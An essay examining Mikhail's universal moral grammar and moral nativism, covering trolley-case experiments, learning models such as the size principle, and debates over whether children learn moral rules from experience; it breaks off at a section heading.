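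Both agents throw a switch, neither touches anyone, and both redirect a trolley that is already a threat. The model distinguishes the two cases only by where the collision with the man belongs in the tree.

| Agent | What saves the five | Collision with the man | Verdict of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | The trolley leaves the main track | Side branch | Permissible |
| Frank | The man's body stops the trolley | Trunk | Forbidden |
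| Ned | The man's body stops the trolley | Trunk | Forbidden |
| Oscar | The heavy object stops the trolley | Side branch | Permissible |

A theory that people object only to hands-on violence predicts that they will judge Ned and Oscar alike. When Hauser's group put the cases to people online, more of them permitted Oscar's act than Ned's, as Mikhail's model predicts, but slightly more than half still permitted Ned's. This is a problem for the model because it puts Ned in the same class as Frank. Mikhail could say that some readers didn't notice that the rescue depends on the man's body, but he would need evidence that these were the people who excused Ned. It seems more likely that the difference between means and side effects influences people's judgments without settling them, and that Frank's push makes people object more.

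Thomson devised the loop case in 1985. In a passage that Pourabdolrahim Seresht Ardebili quotes, she said that some people are more uncomfortable turning the trolley there than in the ordinary case, but she doubted that extra track could make a major moral difference. If she is right, double effect may describe a real tendency in people's judgments that they should resist.

Mikhail also disputes the evidence for Greene's view that an emotional alarm drives verdicts like the one on Frank. Greene scanned people's brains while they judged 25 "personal" dilemmas and 19 "impersonal" ones, and found more activity in emotion-related regions during the personal ones. Mikhail classified the dilemmas as a lawyer would. Of the personal ones, 22 described purposeful battery or intentional homicide, two described sexual assaults, and one described a failure to rescue. Only one of the impersonal ones involved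 purposeful battery, and many of the rest concerned matters such as tax evasion and insider trading. Greene therefore compared violent crimes with a mixture of milder wrongs, and people can feel strongly about violent crime because they have already recognized it as wrong. This is a good objection to Greene's inference, but it doesn't establish Mikhail's alternative. If battery and strong feeling nearly always occur together in these dilemmas, we can't tell from the scans which of them produces the verdict.

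### The argument for moral grammar

Mikhail also makes a more general argument that does not depend on double effect. He argues that people can judge endless new cases, so they cannot be relying on a stored list of verdicts. They also cannot be reacting to the wording of the stories. Ned's and Oscar's stories are worded almost identically yet get different verdicts, while a story about a runaway mine cart could share little vocabulary with Denise's and still get the same verdict. Mikhail concludes that the mind must contain a system of rules and concepts, which he calls a moral grammar, that converts descriptions into structured representations and derives verdicts from them.

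The 1998 paper reports an early test of this idea. In three experiments, 125 adults judged a variety of acts. Their verdicts were widely shared and matched the act trees, but the principles they gave to justify them varied widely, and they could not state the principles that Mikhail and his co-authors thought they were using. Many seemed puzzled when a small change to a story altered their intuitions.

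In his doctoral thesis, *“Ought Implies Can” as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, Kürthy (2019) defends the comparison with linguistics but finds faults in the argument for moral grammar and amends it. He keeps the argument's central conclusion that an explanation of moral judgment has to appeal to abstract principles and the representations they apply to.

The argument makes a strong case for structured representations but a weaker one for stored rules. People can recognize any number of new chairs without a definition of a chair, perhaps by comparing them with chairs they remember. People might likewise excuse Oscar because his act resembles Denise's, provided that they compare the structure of the two acts rather than the wording of the stories. That comparison would require something like act trees but no principle of double effect.

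Mikhail argues that the rules are specifically legal because nobody can describe people's judgments accurately without legal concepts. *A Linguistic Analogy*, a set of teaching notes, explains his point with a case in which a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy person for his organs. Many people condemn the surgeon but allow the trolley to be turned, so they seem to say both that one may kill one person to save five and that one may not. Mikhail answers that these judgments are consistent because only the surgeon commits purposeful battery. His account describes the judgments well, but people may not use the rules that describe their judgments, just as the baseball player does not use an equation to catch the ball. We would also expect the law of battery to match ordinary judgments, since judges and legislators share those intuitions.

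Slides by Mikhail (2017) describe moral judgment as computational, unconscious, inaccessible to introspection, innate and characteristic of the species. Even if the argument for moral grammar succeeds, it supports only the claim that moral judgment is computational.

### Does morality have a syntax?

In 2007, the psycholinguist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob critically appraised universal moral grammar. They asked whether moral competence is a separate mental module, whether it has a hierarchical structure like a grammar's, and whether moral differences between cultures come from parameters. They concluded that the formal concepts of grammar are of limited use for studying morality.

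The case against a moral syntax is that an act tree, unlike the syntax of a sentence, depends on meaning. Syntax sorts words into categories such as noun and verb, which have no use outside language, and its rules apply even to nonsense. Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, for example. An act tree instead consists of causes, goals and harms, and a reader can build one only by understanding what happened.

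Moral judgment, unlike grammar, also requires weighing considerations against each other. A mistake in the verb makes a sentence ungrammatical however good the rest of it is, but double effect requires the good effects to outweigh the bad. Many people who condemn what Frank does to save five lives might hesitate if he could save a city, but Mikhail's four conditions give the same verdict however many lives are at stake. Mikhail could add another justification for catastrophes, since he accepts that special circumstances can sometimes override the rule against battery. But if he adds one each time people's judgments depart from the rules, the model will become hard to refute.

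In *The Natural Logic of Morals and of Laws*, the linguist Jackendoff (2009) favours research into moral grammar but finds Rawls's comparison "a bit shallow". He argues that people acquire a language to communicate, and that their ability to judge sentences is a by-product. The ability to judge people and their acts, by contrast, is the point of moral competence, because it helps determine how we treat them. But if judging is what the moral faculty is for, moral judgments may be more direct evidence about it than judgments of grammaticality are about language.

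Defenders reply that they never claimed a complete match. *Universal moral grammar* says only that the moral faculty resembles the language faculty in some respects. Mikhail mainly takes from Chomsky the method of collecting clear judgments and looking for a set of rules that generates them. *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, a commentary on the essay by Hauser and colleagues, accepts that even a weak analogy can be an important guide for research. This defends the analogy as a source of questions, but a nativist who argues that morality is innate because language is innate needs a closer resemblance.

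### Does the structure belong to action in general?

The courier who woke the baby did nothing wrong, but his act still has a tree. People need to tell goals from side effects to predict or explain what somebody does. In *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, Cushman finds a rich structure in the everyday concept of intentional action, which links what a person believes and wants to what she does and what happens as a result. Moral judgment could draw on this structure without being its source.

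Greene, in *The rise of moral cognition*, goes further and doubts that any distinctive set of mental processes lies behind moral judgment. He compares morality to the category of vehicles. A motorcycle is mechanically more like a lawn mower than like a sailboat, but motorcycles and sailboats are both vehicles because of what they are for. Moral judgments may likewise share a function but have little in common in how the mind produces them.

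Mikhail leaves some room for this, since he describes moral grammar as only "possibly" specific to its domain. He can also point out that some of the conversion rules go beyond understanding an action, because a reader can follow Frank's plan without asking whether the man consented to it. But if most of the tree comes from a general understanding of action, the distinctly moral part of the model is only a few ideas about harm and consent and a short list of prohibitions and exceptions. A child might be able to learn a list that short, so the complexity of act trees is not in itself evidence for moral nativism.

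### Can people judge without principles?

Particularists, the best known of whom is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, deny that morality consists of principles. In their view, a feature that counts in favour of one act can count against another. Kürthy gives the example of John, who is bored and pulls Mary's hair for fun. Fun is usually a reason to do something, but here it makes the act worse. One could write a rule that fun counts in an act's favour unless it comes from hurting someone, but a boxer who enjoys a fair fight is an exception to that rule, and there will be others.

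Particularism is mainly a claim about what makes acts right or wrong, while Mikhail's model is about how people judge them. Particularists could be correct about ethics even if everyone judged by rules. A defender of moral grammar can add that human brains are finite, so some finite system must produce all our verdicts, however many exceptions they contain.

The problem with this last reply is that a finite system need not contain anything we would recognize as a principle. It might combine thousands of small influences, none of which amounts to a rule against battery. Whether a few rules are enough is an empirical question, and Mikhail's rules do reasonably well on the cases he designed them for.

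### Cases outside the model

Nearly all of those cases concern bodily harm. Jackendoff complains that research with trolley cases usually explores only the moral principle against hurting people. Following Haidt, he lists four other concerns of moral systems: fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity.

Judging whether a distribution is fair requires a different kind of representation. If a father gives one twin three slices of cake and the other twin one, he injures neither child, so a tree of his act contains no battery. Seeing what is wrong requires comparing the two shares and asking whether anything justifies the difference. *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, which supports the idea of a universal moral grammar, therefore adds principles of equality and altruism. It holds that a just distribution gives people goods in proportion to some relevant criterion,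 such as work done or need, and that political struggles over justice have mainly been about which criterion to use and who meets it, rather than whether to treat equals equally. The principle is plausible, but it doesn't resolve either of those disagreements by itself.

Kürthy also proposes adding the principle that a person is obliged to do something only if she can do it. If the switch were stuck, Denise would have no duty to turn the trolley, even if the side track were empty. He reports experiments in which ordinary people's judgments follow this principle, and argues that it is a built-in constraint on the moral faculty.

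Loyalty is harder to add because it affects cases the model already covers. Jackendoff suggests making the people on the main track foreign spies, or the man on the side track a member of one's own family, and he expects the answers to change. Mikhail's rules don't consider the agent's relationship to the victims, so the verdict on Denise would stay the same if the man were her brother. If Jackendoff is right about the answers, Mikhail could add a rule about special duties to relatives, but he would have to say how much a brother's life counts against the lives of five strangers. Martin doubts that repairing the model would be enough. He argues from empirical findings that either people lack the innate principles the model attributes to them or a grammar is the wrong model of moral thinking.

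The rules also leave out animals. The prohibition of battery protects only persons, so Frank would not violate it by pushing a large dog off the bridge. Mikhail discusses whether animals can recognize a battery, but not whether people can wrong them by committing one. The model has no rule for the moral judgment that it is cruel to throw a dog under a trolley for a trivial reason.

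## Whether children could learn moral rules from experience

A child can probably learn a short list of prohibitions from the adults around her. According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, she ends up knowing much more than this, so some of her moral knowledge must be innate. Critics answer either that children know less than nativists think or that they have more evidence to learn from.

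### The argument step by step

Prinz rejects moral nativism, but he thinks a good argument of this kind would make a very strong case for it. Applied to morality, it runs as follows:

1. By a certain age, children judge by some moral rule.
2. By that age, they have not had enough experience to pick out this rule from its rivals by general learning.
3. So something innate and specific to morality limits the rules they consider.

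To support the first premise, experimenters have to rule out simpler rules that give the same verdicts. A child who objects to Frank's push but not to Denise's switch may be following the principle of double effect, or she may just think that people shouldn't shove each other.

The second premise is harder to establish because it requires a record of what children hear, see and do, and an estimate of how much a good general learner could learn from it. Nativists have often relied instead on the difficulty of imagining how a child could learn the rules. The philosopher Gilbert Harman observed in 2000 that nobody teaches ordinary people the principle of double effect, and that it is unclear how they could have acquired it from the examples available to them. This is a fair challenge, but someone may meet it with a better account of learning.

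According to the conclusion, the innate limit is also specific to morality. If children are born expecting all rules, including those of games and traffic, to take a certain form, that expectation could explain how they learn moral rules without a moral faculty.

Even in linguistics, the argument is controversial. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz complained in 2002 that it still lacked a single good supporting example.

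### Morals and conventions

The philosopher Susan Dwyer based her 1999 version of the argument on a distinction children draw early. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators found that young children react differently to one child hitting another than to a child wearing pajamas to school. They treat the hitting as more serious, object to it because it hurts someone, and think it would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it.

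Dwyer noted that children begin to draw this distinction between the ages of two and three. Parents punish both kinds of misbehaviour and do not explain the distinction. Parenting styles vary greatly, yet children all over the world seem to arrive at the same distinction. Dwyer doubted that children's surroundings contain enough relevant information, and that every child has access to it, though she did not claim that they contain none.

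Prinz has reservations about the distinction between moral and conventional rules, because going to work naked is a serious offence though it only breaks a convention, and taking the last cookie without offering to share it is a minor offence though it is morally wrong. But he accepts the distinction for the sake of argument and replies that parents teach it without stating it. Studies show that parents tend to respond to moral offences by asserting their power and appealing to rights, and to breaches of convention by reasoning and appealing to social order. Researchers have observed this difference among parents of three-year-olds, and there is evidence of it in Japan and India as well as in the West. Children also learn the distinction from other children, who laugh at a boy who comes to school in pajamas but become enemies of a boy who starts fights.

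Prinz thinks punishment also supplies the emotions on which moral rules depend. Parents everywhere punish children, who come to associate certain acts with feeling bad. The psychologist Martin Hoffman estimated that parents pressure children aged two to ten about 50 times a day to change their behaviour.

Dwyer could answer that children punished for bullying also come to condemn axe murder and embezzlement, which nobody has punished them for. Prinz thinks they can infer this from the general instruction not to harm others. He predicts that children will be bad at guessing what adults think where familiar cases are a poorer guide, as with sexual morality or respect for rank. He challenges nativists to name one moral inference that children make without enough instruction to learn it, and says he knows of none.

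This is a strong reply to Dwyer, because her argument requires that there be no such differences in discipline. It explains less well how children generalise. A child who has heard only "don't harm people" still has to work out what counts as harm and when it is allowed, since a dentist hurts her patients and a thief may hurt nobody.

Raising a child without any moral training would be a more direct test, but it would be unethical. Prinz discusses the nearest historical case, a boy of about twelve who came out of a French forest in 1799, apparently after growing up alone. His teacher, Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, named him Victor. One day, after Victor had worked well for two hours, Itard threw his books around the room and dragged him towards the closet where he had been locked up before. Victor usually submitted to punishment he deserved, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard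 took this as proof that the boy had a sense of justice. But Itard had already spent a long time punishing him for stealing, so Victor was no longer untrained. Victor may also have just been furious at being punished when he expected praise. Prinz points out that rats can react violently to a similar reversal.

### How much there is to learn

Mikhail thinks children know far more than the difference between morals and manners. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), he argues that even young children have something closer to a legal code than to a list of simple commands such as "share your toys", with abstract theories of crime, tort, contract and agency. In his view, neither explicit instruction nor any known process of imitation or socialisation can explain how they acquire it. He is answering the philosopher Chandra Sripada, a critic of moral nativism. As Mikhail interprets him,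 Sripada assumes that children need to learn only the simple commands, which parents can teach by repetition.

Simple commands are not enough. A girl who has learned "Don't hit other children" can't work out from that rule alone what to think of a boy who knocks his sister over while running to catch a falling baby. But she may not need another moral rule to excuse him if she can already tell what he was trying to do. If most of the structure in Mikhail's act trees comes from a general understanding of action, Sripada's assumption is closer to the truth than Mikhail allows.

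The philosopher Kim Sterelny questions the other half of the argument, which holds that children's experience is too poor to teach them moral rules. He agrees with nativists that moral thinking develops reliably and is probably an adaptation. But he argues that adults organise children's surroundings to help them learn. Adults supply toys, games and stories in which virtue succeeds and vice fails, and they scold children before a mistake has serious consequences. Children also experiment. A girl who cheats at a game discovers that nobody wants to play with her, and this matters to her because she wants to belong to the group. Sterelny concludes that no persuasive version of the poverty argument applies to morality.

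Sterelny shows that nativists cannot assume a child's moral experience consists only of parental commands. But a rich environment can still lack information a child needs. Children can learn from fairy tales that cruelty is bad, but few tales compare a harm done as a means with the same harm done as a side effect. To answer Harman, Sterelny would have to say where children encounter that contrast, or how they could learn it without encountering it.

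### The size principle

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) describes how a learner could acquire such contrasts from very little evidence, using a principle of statistical inference that also helps explain how children learn the meanings of words.

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, explains it with dice. In a simplified version of his example, a friend has a six-sided die and a twelve-sided die. She picks one at random, rolls it five times out of your sight, and reads out the results, none higher than six. Either die could have produced those numbers. But each number has a 1/6 chance on the small die and a 1/12 chance on the large one, so the five results together are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times as likely with the small die.

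Moral rules can be related in the same way. Suppose a teacher has one of two rules about litter. The narrow rule forbids pupils to drop it, while the wide rule also forbids them to leave litter that someone else has dropped. Everything that violates the narrow rule also violates the wide one. If a new pupil, Anna, sees the teacher scold five children, all of whom had dropped litter, this fits both rules. But if the wide rule were in force, it would be a coincidence that nobody had been scolded for leaving someone else's litter.

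The size of a rule is the number of possible violations it covers. If each of *n* observed violations fits both rules, then:

Odds on the narrow rule = starting odds × (size of wide rule ÷ size of narrow rule)ⁿ

If the wide rule covers twice as many cases as the narrow one, five examples that fit both rules multiply the odds on the narrow rule by 32. If Anna began by thinking the wide rule ten times as likely, she should now favour the narrow one by about 3 to 1, even though nobody told her that walking past litter is allowed.

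The calculation assumes that the scoldings are a random sample of the violations of whichever rule is in force. If the teacher forbids both but rarely notices a child who walks past a wrapper, Anna has learned much less. It is also unclear how to count the possible violations of a real moral rule, so the figure of 32 illustrates the principle but does not measure a child's actual reasoning.

An act-based rule forbids bringing about an outcome but not allowing it to happen. According to May, a collection of recorded conversations suggests that children mostly hear about what they themselves should or shouldn't do. That would favour act-based rules, because a rule against breaking your own promises is narrower than a rule to minimise promise-breaking by everyone.

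*Rational rules* (Nichols, 2021) extends this approach to double effect. A boy who makes a classmate cry to create a distraction intends the harm, whereas a boy who sets off the fire alarm knowing that it will make her cry causes the harm as a side effect. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they knowingly cause, so a child who hears only about intended harms has reason to infer the narrower rule, which does not cover side effects.

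This partly answers Harman. A child who learned only the narrow rule would excuse a driver who knowingly ran over a pedestrian to save a minute, since the death was a side effect. Mikhail's version of double effect does not excuse the driver, because saving a minute does not outweigh a death. The child still has to learn that the good must outweigh the harm, and the size principle makes her less likely to learn it. May points out that many everyday wrongs, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, are omissions or foreseeable side effects. Nichols can reply that children adopt wider rules when they see people blamed for such things. To test that claim, researchers would need a record of the blame children witness, which nativists also need for their second premise.

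### Experiments on learning rules

Nichols and his co-authors tested the theory by teaching people new rules. They found that a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome was enough for participants to infer that the rule was act-based. The size principle alone does not explain such fast learning well, because if the wide rule is twice the size of the narrow one, a single example shifts the odds by only 2 to 1.

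In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) acknowledge that an innate bias towards act-based rules could explain the result. They propose instead that people form an overhypothesis, a generalisation about what a whole class of things tends to be like. Someone who has opened ten bags of marbles and found only one colour in each will expect the next bag to hold only red marbles after drawing a single red one from it. Similarly, if most of the rules people have learned are act-based, they will expect a new one to be act-based too. This explains the quick inference without an innate bias, but the inference fits both accounts equally well. Better evidence would come from learners who had mostly met rules against allowing bad outcomes. If they came to expect new rules to be of that kind, their expectations would seem to depend on experience.

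Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle on another aspect of rules, whom they cover. They showed 480 adults an island of about 100 cartoon creatures. In most versions, the creatures belonged to two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, and about a third of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers from one group were each identified as breaking a rule. The question was whether the rule also applied to ribbon-wearers from the other group.

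If the rule covers everyone, all four violations are unlikely to come from a small minority by chance, but they could easily come from a large majority. Accordingly, the adults extended the rule to the other group less often when the violators' group made up 20% of the island's population (28% of answers) than when it made up 80% (48%).

The size of the effect fits the principle less well. Four violations from a fifth of the population should multiply the odds of the narrower rule by 5⁴, or 625, so a learner who started with no preference would almost never extend the rule. For the larger group, the factor is only about 2.4. If we treat the share of answers as a learner's confidence, the adults' answers imply starting odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of the wider rule in the first case and about 2 to 1 in the second, so no single starting bias produces both results. People seem to use the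 relevant statistics, but their judgments shift much less than an ideal learner's would.

Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children. Of the usable answers from seven- and eight-year-olds, 33% confined the rule to the group they had seen breaking it when that group was small, compared with 18% when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everyone about 60% of the time in both cases, though the numbers had some effect on how they put the rule into words. These results make it harder to explain in the same way a distinction that appears before the age of three. In other experiments, however, three- and four-year-olds used similar statistics to work out what someone likes, so the younger children may have the ability but not yet apply it to rules.

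### Learning whose welfare counts

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how a child might learn to weigh one person's interests against another's. Cultures differ widely in how they weigh these interests. Hiring your brother is considered corrupt in some societies and a duty in others, so children cannot be born knowing which view their own society holds.

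In the model, each person gives weights to six grounds for caring about someone: being oneself, being kin, belonging to the same group, being a person at all, having a history of mutual help, and belonging to a wider circle of cooperative people. Suppose Maya's weights are 0.3 for herself, 0.4 for kin, 0.2 for her group and 0.1 for all people. Her brother is kin, a member of her group and a person, so his welfare counts at 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. A foreign stranger's counts at 0.1. If Maya can give her brother 2 units of welfare or the stranger 10, she will tend to help her brother, because 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 is more than 0.1 × 10 = 1. If she could give the stranger 20 units, she would tend to help the stranger instead, because 0.1 × 20 = 2 is more than 1.4.

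A child who watches Maya infers her weights from her choices using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. The model is hierarchical because the child also estimates the typical weights in Maya's group and uses them to guess the weights of members the child has hardly met. The child can also predict how Maya will treat a particular cousin without having seen them together.

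A child who has learned what other people value must still form values of her own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suppose that she moves her weights towards those of the people she cares about, and also adjusts them to fit her feelings about particular individuals. If she grows fond of one foreigner, she may start to give more weight to foreigners in general. May describes a similar process in the rapid change in American attitudes to gay people. Many Americans loved a daughter or friend who had come out, and extended their acceptance to other gay people for the sake of consistency.

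The model starts with a good deal in place:

- The learner can put everyone's welfare on a single scale and understands that one person can care about another's.
- She considers the six grounds and already knows who is kin to whom and who belongs to which group.
- She expects people to choose roughly in line with their weights, members of a group to have similar weights, and ties of mutual help to be uncommon.
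- She wants her values to fit those of the people she values, and to fit her own attachments.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model's inference on a simulated society of 20 agents. The simulated learner saw between 500 and 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own relatives and group. It quickly worked out their weights but remained unsure about outsiders. The simulation shows that the method can work if its assumptions hold, but not that children use it.

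The model also doesn't address Harman's puzzle. It weighs only how much each person gains or loses, so if all the people on the tracks are strangers, it treats Denise's and Frank's acts the same way. It therefore complements the size principle, which concerns what a rule forbids and who it applies to.

### Whether the starting assumptions amount to nativism

Every learner must start with some restriction on the rules she considers. Without one, Anna would have to take seriously a rule against dropping litter on Tuesdays while facing north. A moral empiricist must therefore also assume innate abilities, though not specifically moral ones.

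Prinz illustrates the difference with animals. Psychologists have trained pigeons to play toy pianos, but the pigeons learn this through the same conditioning as everything else they learn. A starling can imitate the songs of many other birds, so none of those songs is innate, but it evolved an ability specifically for learning songs. Evidence that moral rules vary and that children learn them is therefore compatible with the nativist view that humans evolved an ability specifically for learning moral rules.

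The size principle, like the pigeon's ability, is not specific to morality, since people also use it for words and dice. An overhypothesis about rules belongs in the same category if people form it from the rules they encounter. The assumptions of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues are a mixed case. Children need to recognise relatives and groups for many purposes, but the model also treats these relationships as reasons to care about someone. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that an inclination to give other people's welfare some weight is part of a universal human core of morality, but leave open whether sensitivity to the six grounds is innate or learned. Prinz could accept the inclination and deny that it is moral, because on his view being fond of people is not the same as thinking it wrong to hurt them. If the inclination counts as moral, the model supports *innate biases* but not *fixed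 principles*, because experience sets the weights.

A moral rule can be wrong whether it is learned or innate. May notes that in Nichols's theory, the child's evidence is mainly what parents and society treat as violations. A child who grew up where only men could vote might use the size principle to infer correctly that her society's rule allows only men to vote, but the rule would still be unjust.

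### Learning from text

May suggests that artificial learners could provide evidence about Nichols's theory. If an AI system could not learn moral rules under the conditions that children face, that might count against the theory. Large language models, which learn to predict text, now offer a related test. Their developers do not build a prohibition of battery or a principle of double effect into them before training. If such a model distinguishes harm as a means from harm as a side effect in new cases, then not every learner needs an innate moral faculty to draw the distinction. Even a modest success, without a close match to human verdicts, would refute the claim that no general learner could acquire the distinction from any data.

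The poverty argument is only about what children can learn from the experience they have. A child hears perhaps tens of millions of words in her first ten years, whereas developers train large models on trillions. A method that works with tens of thousands of times as much language may fail with the amount a child hears.

The difference in kind matters more. Harman argued that nobody teaches ordinary people double effect, but the text used to train a language model is likely to include philosophy papers that state the principle, legal discussions of intention and many arguments about trolley problems. Developers also usually train models further on people's ratings of the models' answers. And if humans do have an innate moral faculty, it helped shape what they wrote, so a model could learn its effects from their writing. A nativist can therefore accept that a model has learned the distinction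 and still deny that a three-year-old could have done so.

A fairer test would train a model only on the amount and kind of speech that young children hear, and check whether it distinguishes intended harm from side effects. Success would seriously weaken the second premise of the poverty argument for that distinction. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model would get only the words, while children also see playmates cry, face angry parents and want to be allowed back into the game.

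## Experiments with trolley cases

How children come to distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect matters only if people do draw that distinction. Psychologists have tested whether they do mainly with variations on the stories about Denise and Frank. They have also asked people to explain their answers, because nativists rely on a gap between people's judgments and their ability to explain them.

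Two earlier psychologists, Jean Piaget and Kohlberg, assumed that conscious reasoning produces moral judgments, so they took the ability to justify a judgment as the main sign of moral maturity (Young, 2013). If they were right, people who judge two cases differently should usually be able to say why.

### Verdicts on four cases

In 1998, Mikhail and colleagues found wide agreement among 125 adults. Mikhail then tested more cases drawn from fields such as criminal law, torts and contracts, a procedure that *Universal moral grammar* calls the Socratic method. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reports the much larger internet study that produced the figures of 89% for Denise and 11% for Frank. Visitors to the study's website came from 120 countries, but all answered in English and most were American.

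Each visitor judged three dilemmas and a control case with an obvious answer, such as whether a doctor with an unlimited supply of a drug may give it to a dying patient whom it would cure. Only 2.7% failed the control. The researchers compared only each visitor's first answer, so that one story could not influence the answer to another. They had about 2,600 first answers for each pair of cases.

| Case | Role of the man's death or injury | Permitted by | Verdict of Mikhail's model |
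|---|---|---|---|
| Denise turns the trolley onto a side track | Side effect | 89% | Permissible |
| Oscar turns it onto a loop, where an object stops it | Side effect | 72% | Permissible |
| Ned turns it onto a loop, where the man stops it | Means | 56% | Forbidden |
| Frank pushes the man off a bridge | Means | 11% | Forbidden |

Comparing Ned with Oscar is the best test of double effect, and their gap of 16 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. But Ned and Frank differ by 45 points, although the model forbids both acts. Most of the contrast between Denise and Frank therefore seems to come from something other than the difference between means and side effects.

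The pattern appeared in every group large enough to test. People who had studied moral philosophy judged Denise and Frank almost exactly as others did. They differed more over the loop, where the gap between Ned and Oscar was 25 points among people with some exposure to moral philosophy and 13 among the rest. Hauser and colleagues found no significant effect of philosophy among people who had judged both loop cases, but so few of them distinguished the cases that the test could easily have missed an effect. Philosophy may teach people to notice the distinction, or it may attract people who already care about it.

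### What people said when asked for reasons

The researchers then examined the explanations of 597 people who had permitted Denise's act and forbidden Frank's. To count as sufficient, an explanation only had to name some factual difference between the stories and treat it as the reason for the verdicts. It was enough to say that Frank touches the man, or that Denise redirects a trolley that was already a threat. Even so, only 30% of the explanations they counted were sufficient. Some people cited a gut feeling. Others defended Denise by saying that five lives outweigh one and condemned Frank by saying that killing is wrong, without explaining why each rule applied to only one of them. The rate was higher, but still only 41%, among people who had been exposed to moral philosophy.

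The researchers had only 23 usable explanations for Ned and Oscar, of which three were sufficient. The true proportion of sufficient explanations could be anywhere between 2% and 34%.

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, ran a more discriminating test. They asked 332 internet volunteers, mostly from the United States, Canada and Britain, to rate 32 stories on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The stories included 18 pairs that differed in one respect, six pairs for each of three principles:

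- The action principle: harm caused by acting is worse than the same harm caused by failing to act.
- The intention principle: harm intended as a means is worse than the same harm foreseen as a side effect.
- The contact principle: harm caused by touching the victim is worse than the same harm caused without touching him.

In one set of stories, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway boxcar, which slows down, saving five people. The researchers compared Evan with three other agents.

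| Principle | Compared with Evan | Average gap in ratings | Sufficient justifications, all six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Jeff could stop the man from falling but doesn't | 0.7 | 81% |
| Intention | Dennis diverts the boxcar, and his lever also drops a man in its way | 0.5 | 32% |
| Contact | Frank pushes the man himself | 1.1 | 60% |

The ratings differed significantly in the expected direction in 17 of the 18 pairs, and in the same direction but not significantly in the last. But people found some of the three principles much easier to explain than others. They usually knew that they considered acting worse than failing to act. When they had followed the intention principle, 22% of their explanations expressed uncertainty about how to justify the difference, and 17% denied that there was a moral difference.

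Many people could identify the contact principle, but some then rejected it. One admitted to having been "fooled" because pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man. People rejected the intention principle slightly more often than the contact principle (17% of explanations against 13%), so anyone who dismisses the influence of contact as a performance error because of such retractions should also dismiss the distinction at the centre of Mikhail's model.

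### Why the gap suggests tacit knowledge

Suppose a woman reliably rates intended harm as worse than harm caused as a side effect, in stories that are otherwise alike. Something in her mind must be sensitive to that difference. If she can't mention it when asked for her reasons, she probably didn't reach her verdicts by consciously applying a principle about it. Similarly, a native speaker can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to say what rule it breaks.

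Failure to justify a judgment is stronger evidence against conscious reasoning than a good justification is for it, provided that the person understood the question and tried to answer it. As Cushman and colleagues point out, people who give a good justification may have worked it out afterwards, so the 81% for the action principle does not show that conscious reasoning produced those ratings.

Tacit knowledge also need not take the form of a principle, just as people can recognise a chair without a definition of one. Cushman and colleagues use "principle" only for a factor that consistently changes people's verdicts, and say they assume nothing about the mechanism behind it. Mikhail and colleagues went much further in 1998. They reasoned that parents do not explicitly teach principles that people cannot state, and proposed that an innate faculty produces them. But children might also learn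 such principles from examples, as Nichols's work on the size principle suggests.

### Moral dumbfounding

Haidt had already described verdicts that people could not defend. In his best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, sleep together once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When Haidt and his co-workers interviewed students about the story, many condemned the pair, citing the risk of birth defects or emotional damage. The interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Some students gave up one reason after another but kept the verdict, a reaction Haidt called moral dumbfounding. He took this as support for his view that people reason mostly to defend what they already feel.

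Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this conclusion in 2015. They found that many people did not believe the story's assurances. A reader who thinks sex between siblings is likely to harm them has a reason for her verdict, and telling her to assume otherwise does not refute it. Other people thought it simply wrong to break a norm against incest, which is also a reason, even if Haidt did not count it as one. Once Royzman and his colleagues accounted for these beliefs, they found very little dumbfounding.

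Cushman and colleagues also argue that Haidt's interviews show that people can't justify the rule "siblings should not have sex", but not that their verdicts follow any more complicated rule. Most people would also struggle to say why harming someone is worse than letting the same harm happen, yet they know that they think so. People can therefore know a principle they hold without being able to justify it. The trolley experiments test only whether people can identify the difference between cases that led to their verdicts, so they are better evidence of tacit knowledge than the story of Julie and Mark.

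But Royzman's objection applies to them too. Hauser and colleagues excluded 267 of the 597 explanations of the verdicts on Denise and Frank because they were blank or added assumptions to the story. For instance, some people wrote that a man's body cannot stop a train, or that the five would hear it coming and escape. If a woman judged Frank's act impermissible because she did not believe it would work, she has given her real reason, and excluding her explanation makes people look less able to explain their judgments than they are.

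Cushman and colleagues have a partial answer. If such assumptions were the real reasons, or if people had clicked the wrong button, they should have given these explanations equally often for all three principles. Instead, they gave them after 9% of the pairs they judged for intention or contact, compared with 5% for action. The researchers conclude that people invented some of these explanations when they could find no better one. That seems right, but the others may have been sincere.

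### Personal force and other explanations

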